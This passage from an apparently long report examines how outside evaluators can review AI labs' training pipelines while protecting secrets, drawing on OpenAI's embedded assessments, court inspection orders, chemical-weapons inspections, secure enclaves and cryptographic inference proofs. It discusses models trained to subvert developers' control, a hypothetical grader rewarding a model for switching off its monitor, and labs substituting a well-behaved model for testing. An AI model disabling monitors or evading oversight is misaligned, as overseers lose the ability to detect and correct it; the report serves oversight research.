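Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. OpenAI's researchers are its main audience and will use its findings to debug training runs and make models safer, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its publications are still not an audit.

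### Access scoped to one question

Limiting evaluators to one question protects secrets that a device search cannot, because an evaluator who never sees a training method cannot tell a friend at another lab about it or take it to a new job. METR, for example, can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, but the agreement doesn't give it access to OpenAI's other runs.

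Restricting an evaluator to one project limits what they could leak, but the amount of protection depends on the project because a lab's valuable methods are not spread evenly. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run probably contains many of its best methods, and records of the model's attempts also show what tasks it trained on. METR's access, though narrow, could therefore still be very valuable to a competitor. Transluce is mainly examining tests, so it has less need to know how OpenAI designs its rewards. A lab that wanted to try admitting a rival's engineer would do better to start with a question like Transluce's.

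Narrow access also limits what an evaluator can conclude. Apollo has four claims to check:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

One clear counterexample from a small part of the evidence would disprove any of the first three claims, but finding nothing wrong in that part does little to confirm them. If a fault affected one of ten stages of training and Apollo could examine only one stage, chosen at random, it would have a 10% chance of picking the affected one.

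The lab usually chooses which projects evaluators examine, so the selection would seldom be random. A lab could steer evaluators away from an embarrassing project, or could overlook a problematic one in good faith. Choosing the largest run, as in METR's assessment, leaves less room for this than letting the lab select "a handful" of models. Transluce can ask for more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

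### Altman's pledge and the dispute with Apollo

Critics soon compared the agreements with what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee with Slack can come across a problem that nobody thought to include in a review's scope. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

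OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which went further. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, and he hopes it will lead to the access Altman described.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The agreement with Transluce partly supports OpenAI's position, because both sides intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

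In September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access an employee has. It also warned in its principles that embedded evaluations might have little value without enough access and resources. Apollo described the November agreement as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible evaluation.

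By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He also accused Apollo of trying to influence a decision while talks were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

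Chen's word "initial" leaves open wider access later, and OpenAI had always divided Apollo's work into two stages. But the materials OpenAI listed in November for the first stage alone included several models and checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Access to one part of one model's training would be much narrower. It might let Apollo check the first claim for that part of training, but it would reveal little about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. In a memo, Nightingale also called the access insufficient to assess Apollo's claims.

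The dispute also shows a practical weakness of scoped access. Because access depends on the question, the two sides have to agree on what the question requires, and the evaluator may not know which records exist. If evaluators had an employee's access, the two sides would need to agree only on exceptions. The argument took up part of an assessment that lasted only four months.

### What Apollo may publish

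Apollo plans two public reports. One will cover the incentives that training creates, and the other will cover tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. In each, Apollo will explain its methods and conclusions and identify any questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo found a grader that gave a model full marks for switching off a monitor. OpenAI could ask Apollo to leave out the task and the grader's instructions, which might help a competitor. It could not object to the conclusion that training had rewarded the behaviour merely because the conclusion was embarrassing. Apollo may also explain how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

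This rule is narrower than Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but it is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive. The most damaging evidence in a report will often be confidential too, so a company can cite confidentiality as its reason for removing it. Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions is therefore more useful than the ban on removing bad news, because Apollo can exercise it without proving why OpenAI wanted something removed.

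A stricter rule applies to discussions with employees. Apollo can publish information based on these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a team had skipped a safety check during training, Apollo could check whether the records lacked an entry for it. If Apollo found no proof, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not publish the account, but it could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

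The rule has some merit. Engineers talking informally may misremember, guess about another team's work or accidentally reveal a trade secret, and a company has reason to object if a public report presents an offhand remark as fact. The rule also encourages evaluators to find records, which are better evidence than memories.

But some problems leave no records, and evaluators need employees' accounts most for those. When a refusal is disclosed, readers learn that something is missing but not whether it is serious. OpenAI might decline because the statement is damaging, wrong or impossible to confirm.

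Asking for an attestation could also expose the source. OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may talk to. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. Even so, if only three approved employees knew about the skipped check, a request to confirm it would leave their managers with three people to suspect. Apollo could reduce this risk by looking for records first and by sending its requests in batches, so that their timing did not point to a particular interview.

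Transluce has editorial control of its report too, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This keeps unreleased products confidential, but the public will not learn from the report about any problems in those models. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, so it can check whether the public version is misleading. However, the committee is part of the foundation's board and is less independent of OpenAI than a regulator would be.

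### Three dismissals

Employees had particular reason to be careful about talking to evaluators. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about six weeks before it announced the programme. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

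OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

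The link to METR comes from Korbak, who said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

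On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They also deny wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of the month to protect whistleblowers at the company.

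Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public statements which account is right. Korbak may have broken a rule while sincerely trying to do his job, in which case both accounts would be partly right. A technical contact has to decide during a conversation how much an evaluator needs to know, and a useful answer about an internal incident will usually contain something confidential.

The dismissals could discourage informal contact, whatever the reason for them. The letter warns that if normal conduct can suddenly cost people their jobs, staff are "left guessing where the line is". A cautious engineer would answer only the question asked, and might not mention an odd result from the week before. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, so such caution would weaken a review even if the evaluators could open every file on their list.

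OpenAI kept METR as one of its four assessors, so the researchers' worst fear did not come true. The pre-approved contacts and the attestation rule may even protect staff, since an employee on the list can show that the company authorised the conversation. But neither makes clear what an approved employee may say. A lab could give each contact a written list of permitted subjects and name someone outside the management chain who could quickly approve other subjects. Staff would need this protection even more if the person asking questions worked for a competitor.

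### The pretraining-loss record

Labs can also decide that information they once guarded is safe to publish. On 22 November, six days after announcing the assessments, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code.

A lab calculates the loss by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss would be −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it would be 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability rose to 0.55, the loss would fall to about 0.60 and the perplexity to about 1.8.

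METR used the published data to estimate, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would have suggested a slowdown.

Competitors learned from the curve that much faster progress in pretraining was possible and roughly when OpenAI had achieved it, which could persuade them to put more effort into finding out how. But the curve does not reveal the methods behind the improvement. A competitor also cannot easily place its own models on the same scale, because it does not have the code OpenAI used as a test. It can only compare how quickly the two companies' losses are falling.

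Anyone can use OpenAI's curve to repeat METR's calculation or dispute its assumptions, which they cannot do with the measures that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Readers still have to trust OpenAI that the data are accurate, but an embedded evaluator could check the data against the checkpoints without publishing anything about how the company trained them.

Anthropic soon released a loss curve for Claude too, according to a headline on the news site that carries Faisal's article. A lab cannot make a published loss curve secret again, but the two releases suggest that labs may overestimate how much secrecy they need. An agreement with evaluators could therefore give each redaction an expiry date, after which the lab would have to publish the information or explain why a competitor could still benefit from it.

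## Court-ordered inspection of source code and training data

OpenAI protected its secrets by choosing what each assessor could see. Judges can't always let a company make that choice, because a lawsuit may depend on the code it most wants to keep from its opponent. For example, a software maker that accuses a competitor of infringing its patent usually needs experts to read the competitor's source code. Courts allow this under a protective order, which specifies who may see the material, where, and what they may do afterwards.

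### The model order in Northern California

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Silicon Valley companies often sue one another, publishes a template protective order for such cases. The *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information* divides secrets into three tiers and gives source code the most protection. A guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that courts have to keep the most sensitive information from the other side's "competitive decision-makers" as well as from the public. An executive who knows a rival's plans may act on them without meaning to.

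The template therefore keeps source code from the opponent's employees, even its in-house lawyers. Outside lawyers may read it, and so may experts who have never worked for either side or a competitor and do not expect to. Before showing code to an expert, a side must send the owner the expert's résumé and name everyone who has paid for the expert's work in the field in the past five years. The owner has 14 days to object. If the sides cannot agree, a judge decides, and the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert. The vetting guards against experts with conflicts of interest, and putting the burden of proof on the owner keeps it from rejecting every competent expert.

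This definition of an expert, applied strictly to AI, would exclude every seconded reviewer. It would also exclude neutral staff who once worked at a lab, and few people learn to train a frontier model anywhere else. The court's notes include a looser alternative that excludes only people who work for a competitor now or expect to.

To prevent copying, experts read the code in a secured room, on a computer with no connection to the internet or other machines. They may not copy any of it onto a recording device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure they are not copying or transmitting anything. The experts can ask for paper copies of the limited portions they need for court papers, but not just to read the code elsewhere. They must lock the paper away and may not scan it, so they cannot rebuild the program a few pages at a time. The inspecting side also keeps a record of everyone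 who has seen the code, which would narrow the list of suspects after a leak.

An optional rule bars anyone who has seen the other side's most sensitive technical material from working on patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Without it, a lawyer who remembered the code for an unreleased product could write a patent claim to cover it, and the client could then sue. The lawyer can still do other work. Compliance is fairly easy to check because patent offices record who files an application, whereas AI labs have no comparable register of who suggested an experiment.

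### How outsiders searched OpenAI's training data

Authors and news publishers have used similar arrangements to find out whether OpenAI trained its models on their work. In the authors' case in California, a magistrate judge adopted terms that both sides had agreed to, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). Visitors would view the data on an offline computer in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, Futurism reported. They would have to show identification, sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their own devices outside. They could take notes on the data but not copy it. OpenAI had never let outsiders view its training data before.

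In a similar lawsuit, authors and Anthropic proposed a protocol for working in such a room. Under their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), the computer would come with the programming language Python and four common packages for analysing data and text. Visitors who wanted other software would have to supply it at least five days ahead, and Anthropic could object. They could type notes on a separate computer and take them away each evening under supervision, but could not paste any data into them. To get an extract, they would save it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers, and Anthropic would have five business days to hand it over or object.

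The protocol also protected the visitors. Anthropic could watch them only from outside the room, and its lawyers were not supposed to read their notes.

The largest inspection took place in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) let outside lawyers and experts who signed an undertaking see documents marked for attorneys' eyes only, along with up to five in-house lawyers who had no part in business or editorial decisions. Microsoft also let four named people at The New York Times, including its publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, see its documents at this level, except those about licensing. A newspaper publisher can do little with a software company's technical plans but could profit from knowing what that company pays other publishers. The same reasoning suggests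 that a rival lab's engineers need stricter limits than almost any other visitor.

OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient way to search its training data for the publishers' articles. It instead offered a "sandbox" in a single room in San Francisco, where it would supply laptops. In a motion asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that their lawyers and experts then flew across the country many times and counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches they had started.

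The publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching on two virtual machines by mid-November, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential Evidence in New York Times Copyright Lawsuit*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. They told the judge that OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines on 14 November (MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that The Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive where The Times should not have been saving its searches. It says that no actual data was lost and that the publishers could run the searches again.

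Whichever account is right, the inspectors depended on machines that the other side controlled. Losing the folder structure could also slow them down considerably, even if every file survived, because they would have to work out which result came from which search.

The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself. OpenAI handed over results nine months after telling the court that it could not do such searches. The publishers now allege that it had been able to do them all along. They rely on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer they questioned for a second time in April 2026. Currier quotes a news report that the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, had ordered the extra questioning because Monaco was badly underprepared the first time. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", and that it had spent hundreds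 of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Wang does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion by early December.

Meanwhile, the two sides fought over records of ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI wanted to withhold to protect its users' privacy. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and held that this step and the protective order together gave users enough protection (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). OpenAI removed the details with an AI tool that made 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million records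 from before it began filtering out copied text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

Courts sometimes order more than inspection in a locked room. In early 2025 the California court ordered OpenAI to give the authors one complete dataset, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) explains. OpenAI had defended a compromise based on 20,000 words and warned that the full dataset would end up on a less secure system. In response, the judge required a new security plan, which the court keeps secret.

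All this evidence bears on whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. In September 2026, almost three years after the Times sued, both sides asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to decide the question without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

### Clean teams in mergers

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. They want to know what they would save by combining, but they remain competitors until the deal closes, and antitrust law restricts what they can tell each other. So they appoint a clean team, usually outside consultants and lawyers, sometimes with a few employees whom the companies keep away from pricing, sales and other competing work. The team sees both companies' data and gives managers only summaries that a lawyer has cleared.

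Suppose manufacturer A buys 40,000 tonnes of steel a year at $900 a tonne, and manufacturer B pays $850. The clean team compares the contracts and reports that A could save $2 million a year by paying B's price. The report mentions no prices, but A's managers can divide $2 million by 40,000 tonnes and subtract the result from $900 to get B's exact price. A careful lawyer would have cleared only a range, such as $1 million to $5 million, which puts B's price anywhere between $775 and $875. Or the team could report one total saving for steel and thirty other materials.

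A clean team for AI labs would also have to avoid reporting combined totals that let one lab work out another's figures, as the same subtraction would work there. If the team told two labs that it had found a total of five graders in their training that reward a model for switching off a monitor, a lab that knew two were its own could infer that its rival had three.

Employees are also less suited to an AI clean team than to a merger clean team. Once a merger closes, both companies' secrets belong to the same owner, so an employee who remembers them does no harm. The companies need to keep that employee away from competing work for long only if the deal collapses. Labs that review each other remain competitors, so they would have the same problem after every review if their own engineers served on the clean team.

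### What a safety review could borrow

A court's rules work partly because a judge can fine people who break an order, make them pay the other side's costs, or stop a party from using evidence. Labs could give an arbitrator some of these powers by contract, along with the power to award agreed damages for a breach such as taking a phone into the inspection room.

The experts also have little reason to leak, since most want to be hired again and do not work for the rival. If they later ask to read another company's code, that company can look up their past clients and object. A seconded reviewer's career, by contrast, depends mainly on the home lab.

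Labs and evaluators could copy the California template's rules on claims of secrecy. The template forbids companies to mark documents as secret indiscriminately. If the other side challenges a marking, the company must justify it, and loses the protection unless it asks the judge within a few weeks to uphold the marking. METR had nobody to appeal to when Anthropic redacted its evidence. An arbitrator with security clearance from the host could read a disputed passage and rule on it within days.

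Other parts of court practice suit a safety review badly. The publishers had their own articles and could search for matching text, but a safety reviewer may not know what a fault looks like until it turns up. Following up a lead may mean opening another training run, writing a new search or questioning the engineer who built the grader. With five days' notice required for each new tool, four such leads in a row would add at least 20 days of waiting, about a quarter of the time METR spent at Anthropic this autumn. Labs also replace their models within months, so a review that moved at the speed of the New York case would finish long after its conclusions had stopped mattering.

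### A clean room for training logs and evaluation code

Safety reviewers would need a room with far more than a laptop with Python. There seems to be no agreed standard design, but the reviews and lawsuits so far suggest what the room should contain.

| Contents | What reviewers would do with them | How the host stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| Index of all training and test runs, including unpublished ones | Choose their own samples and notice gaps | Codenames for unreleased products |
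| Training tasks, graders, scored attempts and checkpoints from several stages | Trace bad behaviour to the reward behind it | Files stay on the room's own isolated network |
| Evaluation code, settings and full transcripts | Repeat a published test | Reviewers take out results, not the code |
| Processors powerful enough to run and briefly train models | Try out a corrected grader or a new test | The host erases the trained copies after the review |
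| Search software and an AI model that works offline | Sift through records too numerous to read | The host scans software before installing it |
| Storage that the host cannot alter, with daily backups | Keep searches, programs and notes | Backups stay on the premises |

Reviewers need the processors because some questions can be answered only by experiment. Suppose they find a grader that gives full marks to a model that has switched off its monitor. Reading the grader's code could raise the suspicion that it caused this behavior, but could not confirm it. To test the suspicion, reviewers could briefly train two copies of an earlier checkpoint, one with the original grader and one with a corrected version. If the first copy then switched off the monitor in 40 of 500 tasks and the second in 5, the grader would be the likely cause.

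The offline AI model would save reviewers a lot of reading. At two minutes each, a million transcripts would take one person more than 16 years of full-time work. Reviewers should be able to bring a model that the host did not make, because the host's own model might share the faults they are looking for. They would still have to check a sample of their model's judgements themselves.

The host should also have to give reviewers a list of its existing tools and past analyses on the first day. A lab can usually search its own records faster than a visitor can. Reviewers could let it run a large search and then repeat part of it themselves to check the answer. The New York dispute shows how much time both sides can lose when they disagree about what the host's tools can do.

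Security staff could watch for cameras and unusual file transfers without reading the reviewers' notes or searches. A sealed log could record every search. The managers under review could not read it, and the arbitrator would open it only if someone suspected a leak.

Reviewers would move freely within the room, but anything leaving it would pass through a release desk, where a neutral clearance officer would check each summary for details a rival could use, including figures that could reveal a secret. The host might get two working days to object, with reasons, and the summary would then go out unless the arbitrator agreed with the host. Computing methods that hide their inputs could eventually replace the human reader for some narrow questions.

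Reviewers can remember what they read however secure the room is, so the people inside should be neutral staff with limits on their later work. Seconded engineers could stay outside and write the checks, much as they might develop test methods on a shared practice pipeline. If an engineer asked how many graders ignore a disabled monitor, the neutral staff could look and send back "three out of forty", and the engineer would learn little that helps a competitor. But each follow-up question would have to pass through the release desk, and only the people in the room could notice a fault that the engineer had not thought to ask about.

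## Inspections that reveal only an answer, in chemical plants and in computing

A host can limit what reviewers remember by letting them learn a result without seeing the secrets behind it. Chemical plant inspectors have worked partly this way since the 1990s, and there are now computing methods for reviewing an AI model in the same way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare plants that work with certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) employs inspectors to check the declarations on site. Many of the plants belong to companies that make pesticides, medicines or plastics using secret processes. Inspectors can usually confirm that a plant is not making weapons without learning how its owner gets more pesticide out of each batch.

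### Managed access

The treaty itself contains the rules on secrecy. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to request only the minimum information it needs. Under Part C of the annex, the host country may tell inspectors which equipment, documents or areas it considers sensitive and unrelated to their purpose. The country may protect these as it sees fit, provided it still shows that it is complying with the treaty.

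Officials from the host country accompany the inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says that escorts in India must keep the inspection within its mandate, protect the plant's confidential information and clear up any doubts. The last two duties can conflict, since the quickest way to clear up a doubt is often to show the inspectors something confidential.

The treaty sets out managed access most fully for challenge inspections, which a member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reserves these for specially designated inspectors. The host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose only a certain number of buildings to enter. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspicion, for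 example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' final report also assesses how much access and cooperation they received, so a host that hides a great deal can expect criticism.

Suppose inspectors suspect that a reactor in a pesticide plant has made a nerve agent. The company covers the control panel, because the settings would reveal its process, but lets the inspectors swab the inside of the reactor and read its purchase records. If the swabs are clean and the records list none of the necessary raw materials, the suspicion becomes much weaker. The inspectors are still less certain than they might have been with the panel uncovered, because the company could have scrubbed the reactor and falsified the records, and the stored settings might have shown that it made the agent.

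The treaty also bars nationals of the country that demanded the inspection from joining the team. That country may send an observer if the host agrees, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees. A similar rule for AI reviews would exclude engineers whose lab had accused the host.

No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well managed access would work against a host determined to hide a weapons programme. Existing experience comes from practice exercises and routine inspections, where the host usually has little reason to obstruct.

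### An instrument that reports only listed chemicals

A chemical sample can settle many doubts, but it can also expose a company's whole process. Inspectors usually analyse samples on site with an instrument that combines gas chromatography and mass spectrometry. According to the OPCW's laboratory, they first extract the chemicals, typically with a solvent such as dichloromethane, and inject the extract into the instrument. The chromatograph separates the compounds, which emerge at different times. The mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments and records their masses, which form a characteristic pattern. Software compares this pattern with those in the OPCW's database.

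Inspectors can also compare the patterns with large commercial libraries of ordinary compounds. This comparison could identify a plant's solvents, additives and half-finished products, which might be enough for a competitor to reconstruct the process. In "restricted" mode, often called blinded mode, inspectors cannot use those libraries. The software reports only matches with the OPCW's list, so the company's other chemicals remain unidentified.

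Inspectors using this mode will miss a weapon that is not on the list. An OPCW presentation put the database at more than 5,000 chemicals covered by the treaty's schedules. The organisation's scientific advisers also wanted data on relevant unscheduled chemicals. A draft decision for the OPCW's governing council later proposed adding by-products, impurities and breakdown products linked to two families of nerve agents. These can show that someone made an agent even after the agent is gone.

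In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent not yet on the schedules. An instrument limited to scheduled chemicals could not have identified it. Laboratories did so because they were free to look for any compound. The treaty's members added Novichoks to the schedules in November 2019.

Inspectors also depend on the host to declare the right plants. The British energy department, DESNZ, tells companies that OPCW inspectors visit to check the country's declarations first hand. A working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers found that countries had been inconsistent in declaring plants that make a broad class of organic chemicals. It suggested that OPCW staff also visit the national authorities and review how they collect data, to be more confident that the declarations were correct and complete.

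Syria shows how much an incomplete declaration can hide. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. In April 2017 the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible. The inspectors had been right that the declared stockpile was gone, but they could not confirm that Syria had declared everything.

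### A private test on protected hardware

A secure enclave does for an AI test roughly what blinded mode does for a chemical sample. It is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. A lab can load its model into the enclave and an evaluator can load a private test. Only the result they agreed to release comes out, so neither side sees what the other put in.

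OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side puts its confidential material on its own server, next to an invented imitation in the same format.
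2. A researcher from either side uses the imitations to write and try out the test code. The researcher also proposes rules on what goes in, how the code runs and who receives the results.
3. Both sides read the code and the rules, then approve and sign them.
4. Both sides check the enclave through a process called attestation. The hardware uses a built-in key to sign a record of the software it is running, and an outside service confirms that this is the software they approved.
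5. The model and the test travel to the enclave in encrypted form, and the approved code runs.
6. The enclave sends the results to the people named in the rules, deletes everything else and shuts down.

The third step protects the lab from a test that secretly copies its weights into the results. With the fourth, the two sides don't have to trust the computer's owner, but they still have to trust the hardware and the attestation service.

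The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, working out and approving what to run. An evaluator who wanted to follow up a surprising result with another test would have to repeat much of that work.

The pilot was tiny and put no real secrets at risk. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a lab would want to hide. An enclave blocks direct access to the weights, but Trask and colleagues warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between processors could leak information about the model.

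In August 2026, Google DeepMind piloted double-blind evaluations on a commercial model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that evaluators tested a Gemini Flash-Lite model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions or the model's responses. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

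This solves a problem that OpenAI had in 2025, when it sent its test prompts to a service Anthropic controlled. It would also let a rival's engineers write a test for a host's model without either company learning the other's methods. However, Flash-Lite is a small model. The largest models need many more processors, and the timing leaks could matter more there. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so evaluators who distrusted Google would want someone else to run the attestation service.

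NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in developing voluntary standards.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An evaluator who cannot look at a model's weights has trouble telling whether the lab supplied the right model. The lab might submit a version that behaves carefully for testing and sell customers another. A cryptographic proof can partly solve this problem.

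Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model, which works like a fingerprint of the weights. If the developer later swaps in different weights, they will not match the fingerprint. For each response, the developer can then produce a proof that the committed model generated it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

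The method relies on a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation was correct, with some of its inputs kept hidden. The proof system needs three properties. An honest developer can always produce a proof that passes (completeness), a dishonest one has almost no chance of passing off a false claim (soundness), and the proof reveals nothing about the hidden inputs beyond the truth of the claim (zero knowledge). The team proved all three for FlashProve's protocol in the proof-checking language Lean. But Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

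In March 2026 Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, still called the cost of existing proof systems prohibitive, with proofs taking hundreds of seconds. FlashProve is much faster. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec gives these figures:

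| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor, or some nine seconds' work for 1,024 tokens |
| Size of one proof | About 18.8 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 to 21 seconds |
| Computing power compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much per processor, and about 94 times at the heaviest load |

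No company would pay 72 times its normal computing bill to prove every response, but a company could prove a sample. Proving one response in every thousand would add about 7% to the bill (72 ÷ 1,000). If a lab secretly used a different model for 1% of its responses, an evaluator who demanded proofs for 300 random responses would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The lab must not know which responses the evaluator will pick until it has sent them, or it could use the approved model for those alone.

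Proofs and enclaves would work well together. An evaluator could test a model with a known fingerprint in an enclave, and the lab could later prove that its customers were getting the same model. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants in a workshop on verifying AI gave this use particular attention, because a lab may modify a model after testing and so invalidate the results. Such proofs could also benefit labs by exposing an insider who had tampered with a model. Anthropic also suggests using them to check whether companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development.

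### Known faults and unknown ones

Whether customers are using the tested model is a yes-or-no question, and the evaluator knows beforehand what would count as each answer. But when searching a training pipeline for flaws, the evaluator often doesn't know what a flaw will look like.

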